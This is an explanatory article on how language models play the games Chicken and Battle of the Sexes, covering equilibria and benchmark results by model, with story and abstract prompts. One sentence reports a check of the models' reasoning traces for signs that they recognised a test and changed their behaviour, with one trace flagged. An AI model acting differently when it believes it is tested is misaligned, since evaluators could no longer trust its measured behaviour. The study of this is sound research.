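# How language models play Chicken and Battle of the Sexes

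## The two games and what standard theory predicts

Chicken and Battle of the Sexes are two-player games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each must swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins, but if neither swerves, they crash. In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different places, and each must choose where to go without talking to the other. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced the game in 1957 with a man who preferred a prize fight and a woman who preferred the ballet. Some authors now call it Bach or Stravinsky and leave out the couple. In both games somebody has to give way, and each player wants it to be the other. Researchers have used Chicken to model nuclear brinkmanship and, under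 the name hawk-dove, animals contesting a resource. Battle of the Sexes can describe two firms that need a common technical standard when each already has its own.

Researchers now test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on both games. Their practical reason is that companies deploy these models as agents that buy or negotiate for users and encounter other agents. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that both agents in such an encounter often run on the same model or closely related ones, partly because users choose from the few most capable models. Two copies of one model at a single-lane bridge face an awkward version of the drivers' problem, because nothing obvious marks either copy as the one that should wait.

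The usual standard for judging how well a model plays is equilibrium, but for these two games it gives a less definite answer than one might expect.

### Terms

A *one-shot* game has a single round, in which both players choose at the same time. A *payoff table* lists every combination of choices and gives each player a number for it. Higher is better, and each player cares only about their own number. A *pure equilibrium* is a pair of definite choices where neither player would gain by changing only their own. In a *mixed equilibrium*, each player chooses at random with set probabilities, and neither can raise their average payoff by changing only their own probabilities. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. He also proved that a symmetric game, in which swapping the players changes nothing, always has an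 equilibrium where both play the same way.

Researchers have to turn a game's payoff table into text before a language model can play it. In the *abstract* condition, the prompt gives the bare rules with neutral labels. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) states the payoffs as plain rules and names the two options F and J, so that associations with a word like "ballet" don't steer the choice. In the *narrative* condition, the model reads a realistic story instead. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 such stories about high-stakes decisions, including 379 games of Chicken and 141 of Battle of the Sexes. Each story has two versions, one from each side's point of view, and neither uses words like "payoff" or "matrix". Experiments also differ in the form of the answer, since Cobben and colleagues ask for one action,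 while Kundu and colleagues ask the model to state a probability for each.

In *self-play*, a model plays a copy of itself, and in *cross-play*, it plays a different model. Neither player in a one-shot game sees the other's choice before making their own, so unless the prompt describes the opponent, a researcher can collect a model's answers in each role separately and pair them up afterwards. Players also can't take turns in a single round, which is how people commonly settle a repeated Battle of the Sexes, as Akata and colleagues note. Their matches ran for ten rounds, so the results are only indirect evidence about one-shot play.

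### Chicken

In Chicken, each player's best outcome is going straight alone, followed by both swerving, then swerving alone, and the worst is a crash. Kundu and colleagues use the following payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Chicken has two pure equilibria, and in each of them exactly one driver swerves. If both go straight, either driver would have done better to swerve, losing 1 instead of 10. If both swerve, either would have done better to go straight, gaining 1 instead of 0. If one swerves and the other goes straight, neither would have done better by switching alone, because the first would have crashed and the second would have given up a win. Game theorists call Chicken an *anti-coordination game* because its stable outcomes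 require the players to do different things.

Chicken differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma only in the order of a player's two worst outcomes. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma used in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In Chicken, mutual aggression is worse than being the only one to yield, so the best reply to an aggressive opponent is to yield, and no action is best against every opponent. A model that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma is following standard theory, but in Chicken the right move depends on what it expects the other player to do.

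In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight with a probability *q* that makes the other driver's two actions worth the same on average. A driver who swerves gets 0 if the other swerves and −1 if not, an average of −*q*. A driver who goes straight gets 1 with probability 1 − *q* and −10 with probability *q*, an average of 1 − 11*q*. The two are equal when 10*q* = 1, so *q* is 10%. If both drivers go straight 10% of the time, neither can gain by changing. Both swerve in 81% of games (0.9 × 0.9), exactly one swerves in 18%, and they crash in 1%. Each driver's average payoff is −0.1, compared with 0 if both always swerved and −1 for a driver who always swerves against an opponent who always goes straight.

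The 10% equilibrium rate of going straight depends on the payoffs in this table. If a crash had a payoff of −100 instead of −10, the rate would fall to 1%. If the payoff were −2, the rate would be 50% and a quarter of games would end in a crash. In general, *q* equals the gain from going straight, compared with swerving, against a driver who swerves, divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from going straight against one who does not (here 1 divided by 1 + 9). Each story in Cobben and colleagues' set has its own payoffs, which the model GPT-5.1 chose between −10 and 10, so there is no single equilibrium rate to compare with a model's average rate of going straight across the stories.

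Even an average that matched the prediction could have several causes. Players might go straight 10% of the time because each one randomises, because one player in ten always goes straight, or because a model always swerves in most stories and always goes straight in a few. Only the first is mixed play by an individual in the textbook sense.

Mutual swerving is the cautious result, because a driver who swerves can lose at most 1, while a driver who goes straight can lose 10. It is also often the best result for the pair. With Kundu and colleagues' payoffs, the total is 0 whether one or both drivers swerve, but mutual swerving leaves neither driver below 0. Cobben and colleagues found that mutual swerving had the highest combined payoff in 61% of their Chicken stories and tied for the highest in another 33%. One side yielding gave a higher combined payoff in only 6.1%.

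Yet mutual swerving is not an equilibrium. A driver who is sure the other will swerve should go straight and get the 1, and the other driver can reason the same way. Mutual swerving is therefore safe only while neither driver counts on the other to swerve. (The equilibrium test assumes that one player changes its move while the other's stays fixed, which Kundu and colleagues question for players who reason alike.) Scores for equilibrium play and welfare will therefore diverge in Chicken, and a pair of models can do badly on equilibrium play because it does well on welfare.

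### Battle of the Sexes

In Battle of the Sexes, each player prefers matching on their own favourite to matching on the other player's, and prefers either match to a mismatch. Affonso's version gives 10 to the player whose favourite they both choose, 7 to the other, and 0 to each if they choose differently.

| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks A** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
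| **Player 1 picks B** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Player 1's favourite is A and player 2's is B. A player *insists* by picking their own favourite and *concedes* by picking the other's. Both players want to match, but they match only when one insists and the other concedes. They therefore have to take opposite roles, as in Chicken.

Both matches are pure equilibria, since a player who switches alone drops to 0. The game differs from plain coordination, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, only in that the players disagree about which match is better. It differs more from the prisoner's dilemma, because neither player has an action that is best whatever the other does, and neither can profit by letting the other down, since a mismatch gives both players 0. Both matches total 17, the highest total in the game. The pure equilibria are therefore also the best outcomes for the pair, unlike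 in Chicken, and the players can miss that total only by failing to coordinate.

In Chicken, a player who swerves avoids the worst outcome, and if both swerve, each gets the second-best. Conceding in Battle of the Sexes offers no such protection. If both players concede, player 1 goes to B and player 2 goes to A, so they miss each other and get the worst outcome, just as if both had insisted.

The mixed equilibrium follows by the same method. Suppose player 2 insists with probability *p*. If player 1 insists, it gets 10 when player 2 concedes, for an average of 10(1 − *p*). If player 1 concedes, it gets 7 when player 2 insists, for an average of 7*p*. These averages are equal when *p* is 10/17, or about 59%. By symmetry, player 1 insists at the same rate. Both players then insist in 35% of games and both concede in 17%, so they match in only 48%. Each player's expected payoff is 70/17, or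 about 4.1.

In Battle of the Sexes, the mixed equilibrium gives each player less than the 7 they would get by conceding to someone certain to insist. In Chicken, a player does better in the mixed equilibrium than by yielding to an opponent who never yields.

The mixed equilibrium also makes a strange prediction about behaviour. Each player's odds depend on the *other* player's payoffs, because they are set to keep the other player indifferent between the two options. Suppose that player 1 came to value A at 20 instead of 10. Player 1 would still insist 59% of the time, but player 2, whose own payoffs had not changed, would begin to insist 74% of the time. It is hard to believe that a person or model that came to care more about the ballet would behave like that without having worked out the equations. The mixed equilibrium is perhaps better used as a reference point than as a forecast.

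### Which player should yield

Each game has two good equilibria, and in each of them one player yields. Equilibrium analysis does not determine which one the players will reach, because the two are mirror images and any argument from the payoffs that player 1 should yield applies equally to player 2. The only equilibrium that treats the players alike is the mixed one, in which they occasionally crash in Chicken and frequently fail to coordinate in Battle of the Sexes.

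Two players in the same position need something outside the payoff table to settle which of them yields. Game theorists call this *symmetry breaking*. A traffic rule can do it, or one driver reaching the bridge first. A coin flip that both players can see does it fairly. If heads means the prize fight and tails the ballet, the pair in Affonso's game always matches and each player averages 8.5, about double the mixed equilibrium's 4.1. Neither player has a reason to ignore the coin as long as the other follows it.

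Players need somewhat different cues to coordinate in the two games. In Battle of the Sexes a cue about the options is enough, because two players who both pick the first-listed place will meet there. In Chicken, two drivers who both take the first-listed action either both swerve or both go straight, so they need a cue that tells them apart. Trivial details such as the order of the options can therefore produce success in a Battle of the Sexes experiment that has little to do with strategy. Affonso draws the letters for the options at random and shuffles their order so that these effects average out.

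A player with no cue and no theory of the opponent might treat the opponent's choice as a coin toss. In Chicken, on the payoffs above, going straight then averages −4.5 and swerving averages −0.5, so this player swerves. In Battle of the Sexes, insisting averages 5 and conceding averages 3.5, so the same player insists. Two such players would never crash in Chicken and would never meet in Battle of the Sexes. This account is cruder than equilibrium, but it makes a definite, testable prediction for each game. A model that swerves in Chicken and also concedes in Battle of the Sexes doesn't fit it, and is perhaps deferring to the other side out of habit.

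### The four outcomes of each game

Each game can end in four ways. The percentages are the shares that the mixed equilibrium gives for the two worked tables.

| Game | Outcome | Payoffs | Share | Pure equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Mutual yielding: both swerve | 0, 0 | 81% | No |
| Chicken | Only player 1 swerves | −1, 1 | 9% | Yes |
| Chicken | Only player 2 swerves | 1, −1 | 9% | Yes |
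| Chicken | Crash: both go straight | −10, −10 | 1% | No |
| Battle of the Sexes | Match on player 1's favourite | 10, 7 | 24% | Yes |
| Battle of the Sexes | Match on player 2's favourite | 7, 10 | 24% | Yes |
| Battle of the Sexes | Miscoordination: both insist | 0, 0 | 35% | No |
| Battle of the Sexes | Miscoordination by mutual yielding: both concede | 0, 0 | 17% | No |

Published scores often combine some of these rows. Cobben and colleagues' main measure is the share of games in which a pair reaches the highest combined payoff. In Chicken, that usually means both drivers swerve, and a miss may be a crash or just one driver letting the other through. In Battle of the Sexes, any match counts, and a miss may come from two stubborn players or two deferential ones. Both kinds of miss are scored the same, though the stubborn pair needs one player who is readier to concede and the deferential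 pair needs one who is readier to insist.

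## Chicken: do models swerve or go straight?

Most recent language models swerve. When Cobben and colleagues paired each of 15 models with itself in their 379 Chicken stories, both copies swerved in 77% of games on average. Exactly one swerved in 13%, and the other 10% ended in a crash or without a usable answer. The most cautious models almost never went straight, while the boldest crashed in perhaps two games out of five.

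Why models swerve is harder to establish. A player will swerve if it fears the crash or if it cares about the other driver. A player following the mixed equilibrium will also swerve most of the time if the payoff for crashing is low enough.

### How Cobben and colleagues built the test

The stories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of harms that AI might cause or worsen. GPT-5.1 read its 1,612 entries and picked out 604 that involved several parties whose choices affect one another. It then matched each risk to the games that could describe it, on average about three of the six available. It wrote the two versions of the story and assigned the payoffs for each pairing of risk and game. Finally, it graded the stories for realism and fit with the game. Cobben and colleagues kept 379 of the 386 Chicken stories.

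GPT-5.1 did the sorting, writing and grading, and is also one of the 15 players. Two checks help a little. A program confirmed that the payoffs in 378 of the 379 stories have the order that Chicken requires. Two annotators sorted 30 stories into the six games without seeing the payoffs and agreed with each other on 26, although only five of the 30 were Chicken. Neither check shows that a reader would find the outcomes as good or bad as the payoffs imply.

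In each story, the narrator faces a decision and the model recommends an action to them. Cobben and colleagues list this advisory role as a limitation, because a model acting directly for a user may behave differently. The prompt also contains no information about who advises the other side.

Each model answered each version once. To see how much chance affected the results, Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five times on a sample of stories from all six games. On average, 92% of the runs matched the most common outcome for their story, so the models' advice is fairly consistent. Another model checked the reasoning for signs that the players had realised they were being tested and changed their behaviour, and it flagged one of 478 Chicken traces.

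### Results by model

| Model | Both swerve | Exactly one swerves | Crash or no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 92% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 8% | 2% |
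| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 17% | 15% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen3 30B | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Average | 77% | 13% | 10% |

The first column is the share of games that gave the worse-off player as much as possible, which in Chicken means both players swerved. The second is the share that ended in a pure equilibrium. The third is the remainder, so it includes refusals and answers that Cobben and colleagues' program could not read.

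Unreadable answers matter most for Qwen3 30B. Its accuracy across all six games is 33% when Cobben and colleagues count these answers as wrong and 43% when they leave them out. Nearly a quarter of its games must therefore have had no usable result, and its true crash share in Chicken may be well below 37%. The same comparison gives only about 6% unusable games for Qwen3 8B, so most of its 42% were probably crashes. Grok 4.1 Fast has the same accuracy either way, which makes 21% a fair estimate of its crash share. Cobben and colleagues report a baseline crash rate of 6% for the six models in a later experiment.

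Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 hardly ever recommended going straight. Grok 4.1 Fast did so about 40% of the time, and confusion about the game probably doesn't explain this. When Cobben and colleagues asked the models to name the game in a story, Grok was right 91% of the time, about as often as Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Confusion is a better explanation for Llama 3.2 3B's recommendations, since it named the game correctly only 11% of the time.

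In Chicken, the models' average score is only about one point lower in cross-play than in self-play. Bold models score higher in cross-play, while cautious ones score lower. Qwen3 8B scores 19 points higher with other models than with itself, and Claude 4.5 Opus scores 8 points lower. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

### Why the headline score is a poor guide in Chicken

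Cobben and colleagues' main score rewards the highest combined payoff, which in Chicken does not always come from mutual swerving. If both drivers swerve, each gets R. If only one swerves, that driver gets S and the other gets T. Mutual swerving therefore has the higher total when 2R is greater than T + S. With Kundu and colleagues' payoffs, both totals are 0. If a win were worth 2 instead of 1, the pair would do best if only one driver swerved, although each driver would face almost the same problem.

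Most of the stories are almost as finely balanced. In 69% of them, the gap between the two totals is no more than a tenth of the range from the story's best payoff to its worst. No prisoner's dilemma story in the benchmark is that close. The narrative condition also omits these numbers and describes the outcomes only in words. A model can therefore lose credit over a difference of a point or two that GPT-5.1 assigned but the story doesn't mention.

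A model that always swerved would score about 94%, since mutual swerving is best or tied for best in that share of the stories. Both copies of Claude 4.5 Opus swerve in 97% of games, but it scores 92% because some of those games use stories where mutual swerving is not best. Grok 4.1 Fast scores 54%, although both its copies swerve in 40% of games, because a game in which only one copy swerves also counts as a success when mutual swerving ties for the best total.

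Cobben and colleagues measured the problem by replacing the payoffs 1,000 times with random numbers in the same order, while leaving the models' choices alone. In Chicken the best outcome for the pair changed in 67% of the draws, mostly because ties broke. The ranking of the models over all six games barely moved. The score is good enough for ranking models, but its absolute level in Chicken depends heavily on arbitrary numbers. (The average score happens to be 77%, the same as the share of games in which both copies swerve. The second figure does not depend on how the totals compare and is the better one to quote.)

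### What happens without the story

Cobben and colleagues gave 14 of the models the same games in the abstract condition, with actions called A and B. Nearly all cooperation disappeared in the prisoner's dilemma, but the average score in Chicken rose by 2 points. The table compares the two games for some of the models by the share of games that reached the highest combined payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma stories, that outcome is always mutual cooperation.

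| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, story | Prisoner's dilemma, abstract | Chicken, story | Chicken, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 0% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% | 91% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% | 88% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% | 91% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 0% | 87% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% | 54% | 92% |

When Grok 4.1 Fast was given only the payoffs, without a story, its score rose by 38 points, and the share of its games in which exactly one copy swerved fell from 39% to about 2%. It then swerved as reliably as the Claude models, so something in the stories makes it less likely to swerve. The stories may make the prize for winning more vivid than the penalty for crashing, but we can't tell from the scores whether that is the reason.

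Llama 3.2 3B instead lost 47 points, though probably not because it became aggressive. It may have picked the same letter every time, whatever the payoffs. That would explain why, in the abstract condition, it defected in every prisoner's dilemma, matched its copy in every game of plain coordination, and never reached the good outcome in the benchmark's No Conflict games, where the same action is best for everyone. Without Llama 3.2 3B, the average rise in Chicken is about 6 points.

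### Equilibrium play, concern for others or caution

The abstract results can be used to test whether the models randomise as the mixed equilibrium requires. All payoffs in the benchmark are whole numbers from −10 to 10, so in Chicken, going straight instead of swerving gains at least 1 against a driver who swerves and loses at most 18 against one who does not. The equilibrium rate of going straight is therefore at least 1 in 19 and, by the same argument, at most 18 in 19. If two players randomised at any rates in this range, exactly one of them would swerve in at least 10% of games. Leaving Llama 3.2 3B aside, eight of the models had exactly one player swerve in 4% of games or fewer, so they were not randomising at equilibrium rates.

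Models that always swerved might still have worked out the equilibrium. A model that calculated a 90% chance of swerving but had to name one action could reasonably answer "swerve" every time. In Kundu and colleagues' baseline, where the models stated probabilities, most swerved about 90% of the time, which is the equilibrium rate for the game's payoffs. A model that was only trying to avoid the crash would have little reason to swerve less than 100% of the time, so some of these models probably did the calculation.

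Concern for the other side is a poor explanation for why several models swerve. A model that wanted the best total for both parties would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma as well as swerve in Chicken. Yet two copies of DeepSeek V3.2 both cooperated in only 8% of the prisoner's dilemma stories, while both swerved in 93% of the Chicken stories. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 18% and 95%. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperates in nearly all the stories of both kinds, so concern for others could explain its swerving there. When the games are presented without a story, though, Opus always defects in the prisoner's dilemma and still swerves in Chicken.

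When the games have no story, Opus plays as a self-interested but cautious player would. Defecting avoids the worst payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, which goes to a player who cooperates alone, and swerving avoids the worst payoff in Chicken. But avoiding the worst payoff cannot be the whole explanation, because the models break that rule in Stag Hunt, another of the six games. In Stag Hunt, each player chooses between a safe option and a risky one that pays more only if both take it. A player following the rule would always choose the safe option, but in the abstract version both copies of Opus took the risk in 90% of games, and even DeepSeek V3.2's copies both took it in 32%.

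Payoffs in Stag Hunt run from 0 to 10, while every Chicken game has at least one negative payoff and a crash that is meant to be disastrous. The models may be reacting to that one very bad outcome in Chicken without being risk-averse in general.

The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. Cobben and colleagues collected 12,255 reasoning traces from four models (both Claude models, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.2) across all six games. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, labelled each trace with whichever of eight kinds of reasoning it contained, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of two human experts on a sample of 60. Catastrophe prevention, which means explicitly aiming to avoid the worst outcome even if that lowers expected value, was more common in Chicken than in any other game. Reasoning about the total benefit to everyone was most common in the prisoner's dilemma.

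This evidence only weakly suggests that models swerve out of caution. The Chicken stories describe disasters, so a model could hardly explain its advice without mentioning them, whatever led it to swerve. The label also doesn't identify whom the advice is meant to protect from catastrophe. In a story about national security or public health, a crash may hurt the narrator, the rival and many other people.

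### Payoffs that separate the explanations

If a crash is far worse than yielding, nearly every explanation of a model's choice predicts that it will swerve. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) used a version of Chicken in which a crash is only slightly worse than yielding. They called the game snowdrift, another name for Chicken, and labelled the actions C and D.

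| | Player 2 swerves (C) | Player 2 goes straight (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves (C)** | 5, 5 | 3, 10 |
| **Player 1 goes straight (D)** | 10, 3 | 2, 2 |

If the other driver swerves with probability *y*, swerving gives an average payoff of 3 + 2*y* and going straight gives 2 + 8*y*. These are equal when *y* is 1/6, so players in the mixed equilibrium swerve one time in six and crash in 69% of games. With Kundu and colleagues' payoffs, players in equilibrium swerve 90% of the time and crash in 1% of games. A model that nearly always swerves is therefore close to equilibrium with Kundu and colleagues' payoffs but very far from it with the first set.

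The next table shows how often different kinds of player would swerve in the two versions of Chicken and cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The player in the last row has no idea what the other will do, so it treats the other's two actions as equally likely.

| What the player does | Chicken, Kundu and colleagues' payoffs | Chicken, Lorè and Heydari's payoffs | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
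| Randomises at the equilibrium rate | 90% | 17% | 0% |
| Maximises its own average payoff, treating the opponent as a coin toss | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Avoids its own worst result | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Maximises the combined payoff | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The four players are almost indistinguishable in the first version of Chicken. Lorè and Heydari's payoffs separate the player who guards against the worst outcome from the one who goes by the average payoff, and the prisoner's dilemma then identifies the player who goes by the total payoff. But in a symmetric game of Chicken, a player who assumes the opponent is equally likely to choose either action always chooses the action that is more likely in the mixed equilibrium. So if a model has to name a single action, we can't tell from its answer whether it made that assumption or calculated the equilibrium.

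Cobben and colleagues' abstract games could provide a similar test for newer models, because their payoffs vary. Researchers would only need to split the games by whether the equilibrium rate of going straight is above or below half, then compare how the models play in each group. A model that swerved equally often in both groups would be avoiding the crash or looking after both players. A model that went straight in the games with the higher equilibrium rate would be weighing its own payoffs.

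### How older models played across social contexts

Lorè and Heydari had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, which are now several generations old, play their game in five settings: a meeting between two chief executives, talks on environmental policy between industry leaders, a diplomatic summit, a discussion between colleagues seeking promotion, and a chat between friends. Each model played 300 times in each setting. They prompted the models to aim for the highest possible score and to answer with one letter.

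GPT-4 mostly went straight, but it always swerved with a friend. Its choices in snowdrift closely resembled those in the prisoner's dilemma, although they varied more and it was somewhat more willing to swerve in the environmental talks. Lorè and Heydari conclude that GPT-4 sorts games into two broad types and misses the finer differences. When they asked it to explain a choice in Stag Hunt, it mistook the game for a prisoner's dilemma.

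Their payoffs make this a hard test, however. The prompts for snowdrift and the prisoner's dilemma are identical except that the numbers 2 and 3 are swapped, and the equilibrium rate of cooperation is only 17% in snowdrift, compared with 0% in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who assumed the opponent was equally likely to choose either action would go straight in snowdrift, defect in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperate in the other two games that Lorè and Heydari used. GPT-4 did roughly that in every setting except the one with a friend. Its choices also fit an even simpler rule. Lorè and Heydari (2024) observe in the journal version of the study, *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, that GPT-4 chose selfishly when the selfish action could win 10 points and cooperatively when mutual cooperation earned each player 10.

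LLaMa-2 mixed its choices more and went straight less often than GPT-4. It swerved most with a friend and next most in the environmental talks, and it went straight more often as a chief executive than as a diplomat or a colleague. Lorè and Heydari suggest that mixing may show that a model recognises both actions as reasonable. But it may show only that the model was unsure, since LLaMa-2 sometimes defected in a game where cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

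GPT-3.5 came close to the equilibrium rate in snowdrift in every setting, but this is probably a coincidence rather than the result of strategic reasoning. It defected in most games, including the one where cooperating is always better. When Lorè and Heydari asked it to explain a choice in snowdrift, it listed the payoffs correctly, including the 10 points it could earn, and then called 5 points each the highest possible outcome for its firm.

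The friendly setting also changes the model's goal. Its prompt asks the model to choose whatever most benefits the friendship and fits its personal values, while the chief executive's prompt asks for the largest profit. GPT-4 may therefore have swerved with a friend because the prompt gave it a different goal. The letters C and D could also have influenced the models, because game theorists use them as standard abbreviations for "cooperate" and "defect".

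### Snowdrift tables that are not Chicken

Some published results for "snowdrift" do not apply to Chicken because the payoffs are in the wrong order. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents running on GPT-4o could coordinate by exchanging numbers. In their snowdrift table, each player gets 3 if both choose the first action and 1 if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the player who chose the first action gets 0 and the other gets 5.

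In Chicken, a player facing an aggressive opponent does better by yielding. In Buscemi and colleagues' table, that player would get 0 by yielding and 1 by being aggressive, so aggression is always better and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. They describe some of their other payoffs as penalties, where lower is better, but reading this table that way also gives a prisoner's dilemma, because the first action is always better and yet two players who both take it do worse than two who both avoid it. The table is identical to the one they print for the prisoner's dilemma, with the two actions swapped.

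The mistake may be only in the printed table, not in the prompts. Even so, the paper's finding that communication made no visible difference in one-shot snowdrift is not reliable evidence about Chicken.

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) puts the payoffs in the correct order for Chicken, with 5 for going straight alone, 3 each if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and 0 for a crash. Its agents swerved 53% of the time, against an equilibrium rate of one in three. But they played 20 rounds in a row, and each was prompted with one of 16 personality types. They cooperated almost as often in the prisoner's dilemma, at 49%, so the personalities probably mattered more than the payoffs.

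## Battle of the Sexes: do models insist or concede?

When two copies of one language model play Battle of the Sexes, they choose the same option about half the time, which is no better than tossing coins. Across the 141 stories that Cobben and colleagues wrote for this game, the 15 models matched 47% of the time on average. They usually seem to fail because both copies insist on the option they prefer. When the models see only the payoffs, without a story, most match in fewer than one game in five.

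### Results by model

In these stories, two parties prefer different options, often standards or policies, but both do badly if they don't choose the same one. GPT-5.1 assigned payoffs between 0 and 10, so a mismatch is far less harmful than the crash in Chicken. A program confirmed that the payoffs were in the right order in 137 of the 141 stories.

| Model | Highest total, story | Any match, story | Highest total, abstract |
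|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 68% | 71% | 11% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 66% | 67% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57% | 58% | not run |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 57% | 28% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 56% | 14% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50% | 52% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48% | 50% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 45% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 46% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 40% | 23% |
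| Qwen3 8B | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37% | 38% | 94% |
| Qwen3 30B | 28% | 29% | 9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 23% | 26% | 36% |
| Average | 47% | 49% | 23% |

The first column of figures is Cobben and colleagues' main score, the share of games with the highest combined payoff. In a few stories one match has a higher total than the other, and a pair that settles on the lower one gets no credit. The next column counts every match, so it is a slightly better measure of whether the copies coordinated. The main score is much less sensitive to the exact payoffs here than in Chicken. When Cobben and colleagues replaced the payoffs with random numbers in the same order, the best outcome never changed.

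Over 141 games, two players choosing by coin toss would usually match 42% to 58% of the time. Eight of the 15 models fall in that range. Only the two Claude models are clearly above it, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Nano, Llama 3.2 3B and both Qwen models are below it. Some of Qwen3 30B's failures are unusable answers.

The models' choices are also less consistent than in Chicken. In Cobben and colleagues' repeated runs of 50 of these stories, a typical model's score had a standard deviation of about 6 points, compared with 2 or 3 in Chicken and about 7 for coin tosses. A pair that matches in one story may therefore fail to match when the same story is run again.

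### Both insist or both concede

Suppose a model insists with probability *p* in either role and ignores everything else in the story. Two copies match if exactly one of them insists, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This peaks at 50%, when *p* is one half, so two identical players can't beat a coin toss by being more yielding or more stubborn. To do better, they need a cue that both can see and that favours one option over the other. The Claude models must be using such a cue in at least some of the stories.

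The formula also shows why a low score can't distinguish insisting too often from conceding too often. GPT-5 Nano's 26% is equally consistent with insisting 85% of the time and conceding 85% of the time.

Models match about 6 points more often in cross-play than in self-play. Cobben and colleagues attribute this to "symmetric insistence", meaning that each copy in self-play holds out for its own favourite. The gain is weak evidence for insistence, because it shows only that some models insist more readily than others. It would also appear if most of the models conceded too readily. The abstract results, described below, are better evidence that insistence is the more common failure.

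GPT-5.2 may be an exception. It matches itself in 40% of games but matches other models in about 62%. Being below 50% with itself and above 50% with others suggests that it tends to take the opposite role from most of its partners. Skill at spotting which option a story favours would not explain this gap on its own, because GPT-5.2 would then match its own copy at least as often. If most models lean towards insisting, GPT-5.2 leans towards conceding, and many of its self-play failures happen because both copies gave way. This is inferred from the matching rates, which would be the same if every role were reversed.

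GPT-5 Nano gains almost as much from other partners (21 points), but it matches them in only about 45% of games. This is consistent with it leaning the same way as the majority, but more strongly, so its failures are more likely to come from both players insisting.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, found an even higher rate of failure with GPT-4o. They used payoffs of 10 and 7, as in Affonso's version, and told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish. In ten-round games without messages, the agents almost always failed to coordinate in the first round, which is close to a one-shot game because neither agent has any history to go on.

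The experiment included pairs with one cooperative and one selfish agent. If cooperative agents had always conceded and selfish ones had always insisted, these pairs would have chosen the same option from the start. Evidently, the personalities didn't determine the agents' choices that reliably. Pairs with selfish agents earned less, as we would expect if both insisted. But Buscemi and colleagues ran each setup only ten times, and the results varied widely between English, Arabic and Vietnamese.

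### What happens without the story

In the abstract condition, the average score fell by 23 points. Leaving out Llama 3.2 3B, which behaved very differently from the rest, the fall was 30 points. Claude 4.5 Opus, the best model with stories, dropped from 68% to 11%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B fell to 9%. Apart from Llama 3.2 3B, only GPT-5 Nano improved. (For 11 of the 141 games, the abstract prompts used slightly different payoffs from the final dataset, which changes the drop by about 2 points for a typical model.)

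Two copies of a model can coordinate on a bare table, at least when the players have to match and don't care which option they match on. In the abstract version of this plain coordination game, 13 of the same 14 models matched in at least 95% of games. Only the labels or their order could have guided them, so presumably both copies usually picked A.

Battle of the Sexes has the labels too, and two copies that both picked A would match every time. Most models stop coordinating this way once one of the options gives them a higher payoff. In the abstract game, they therefore have a shared cue that works, but they seem to abandon it for the option they prefer.

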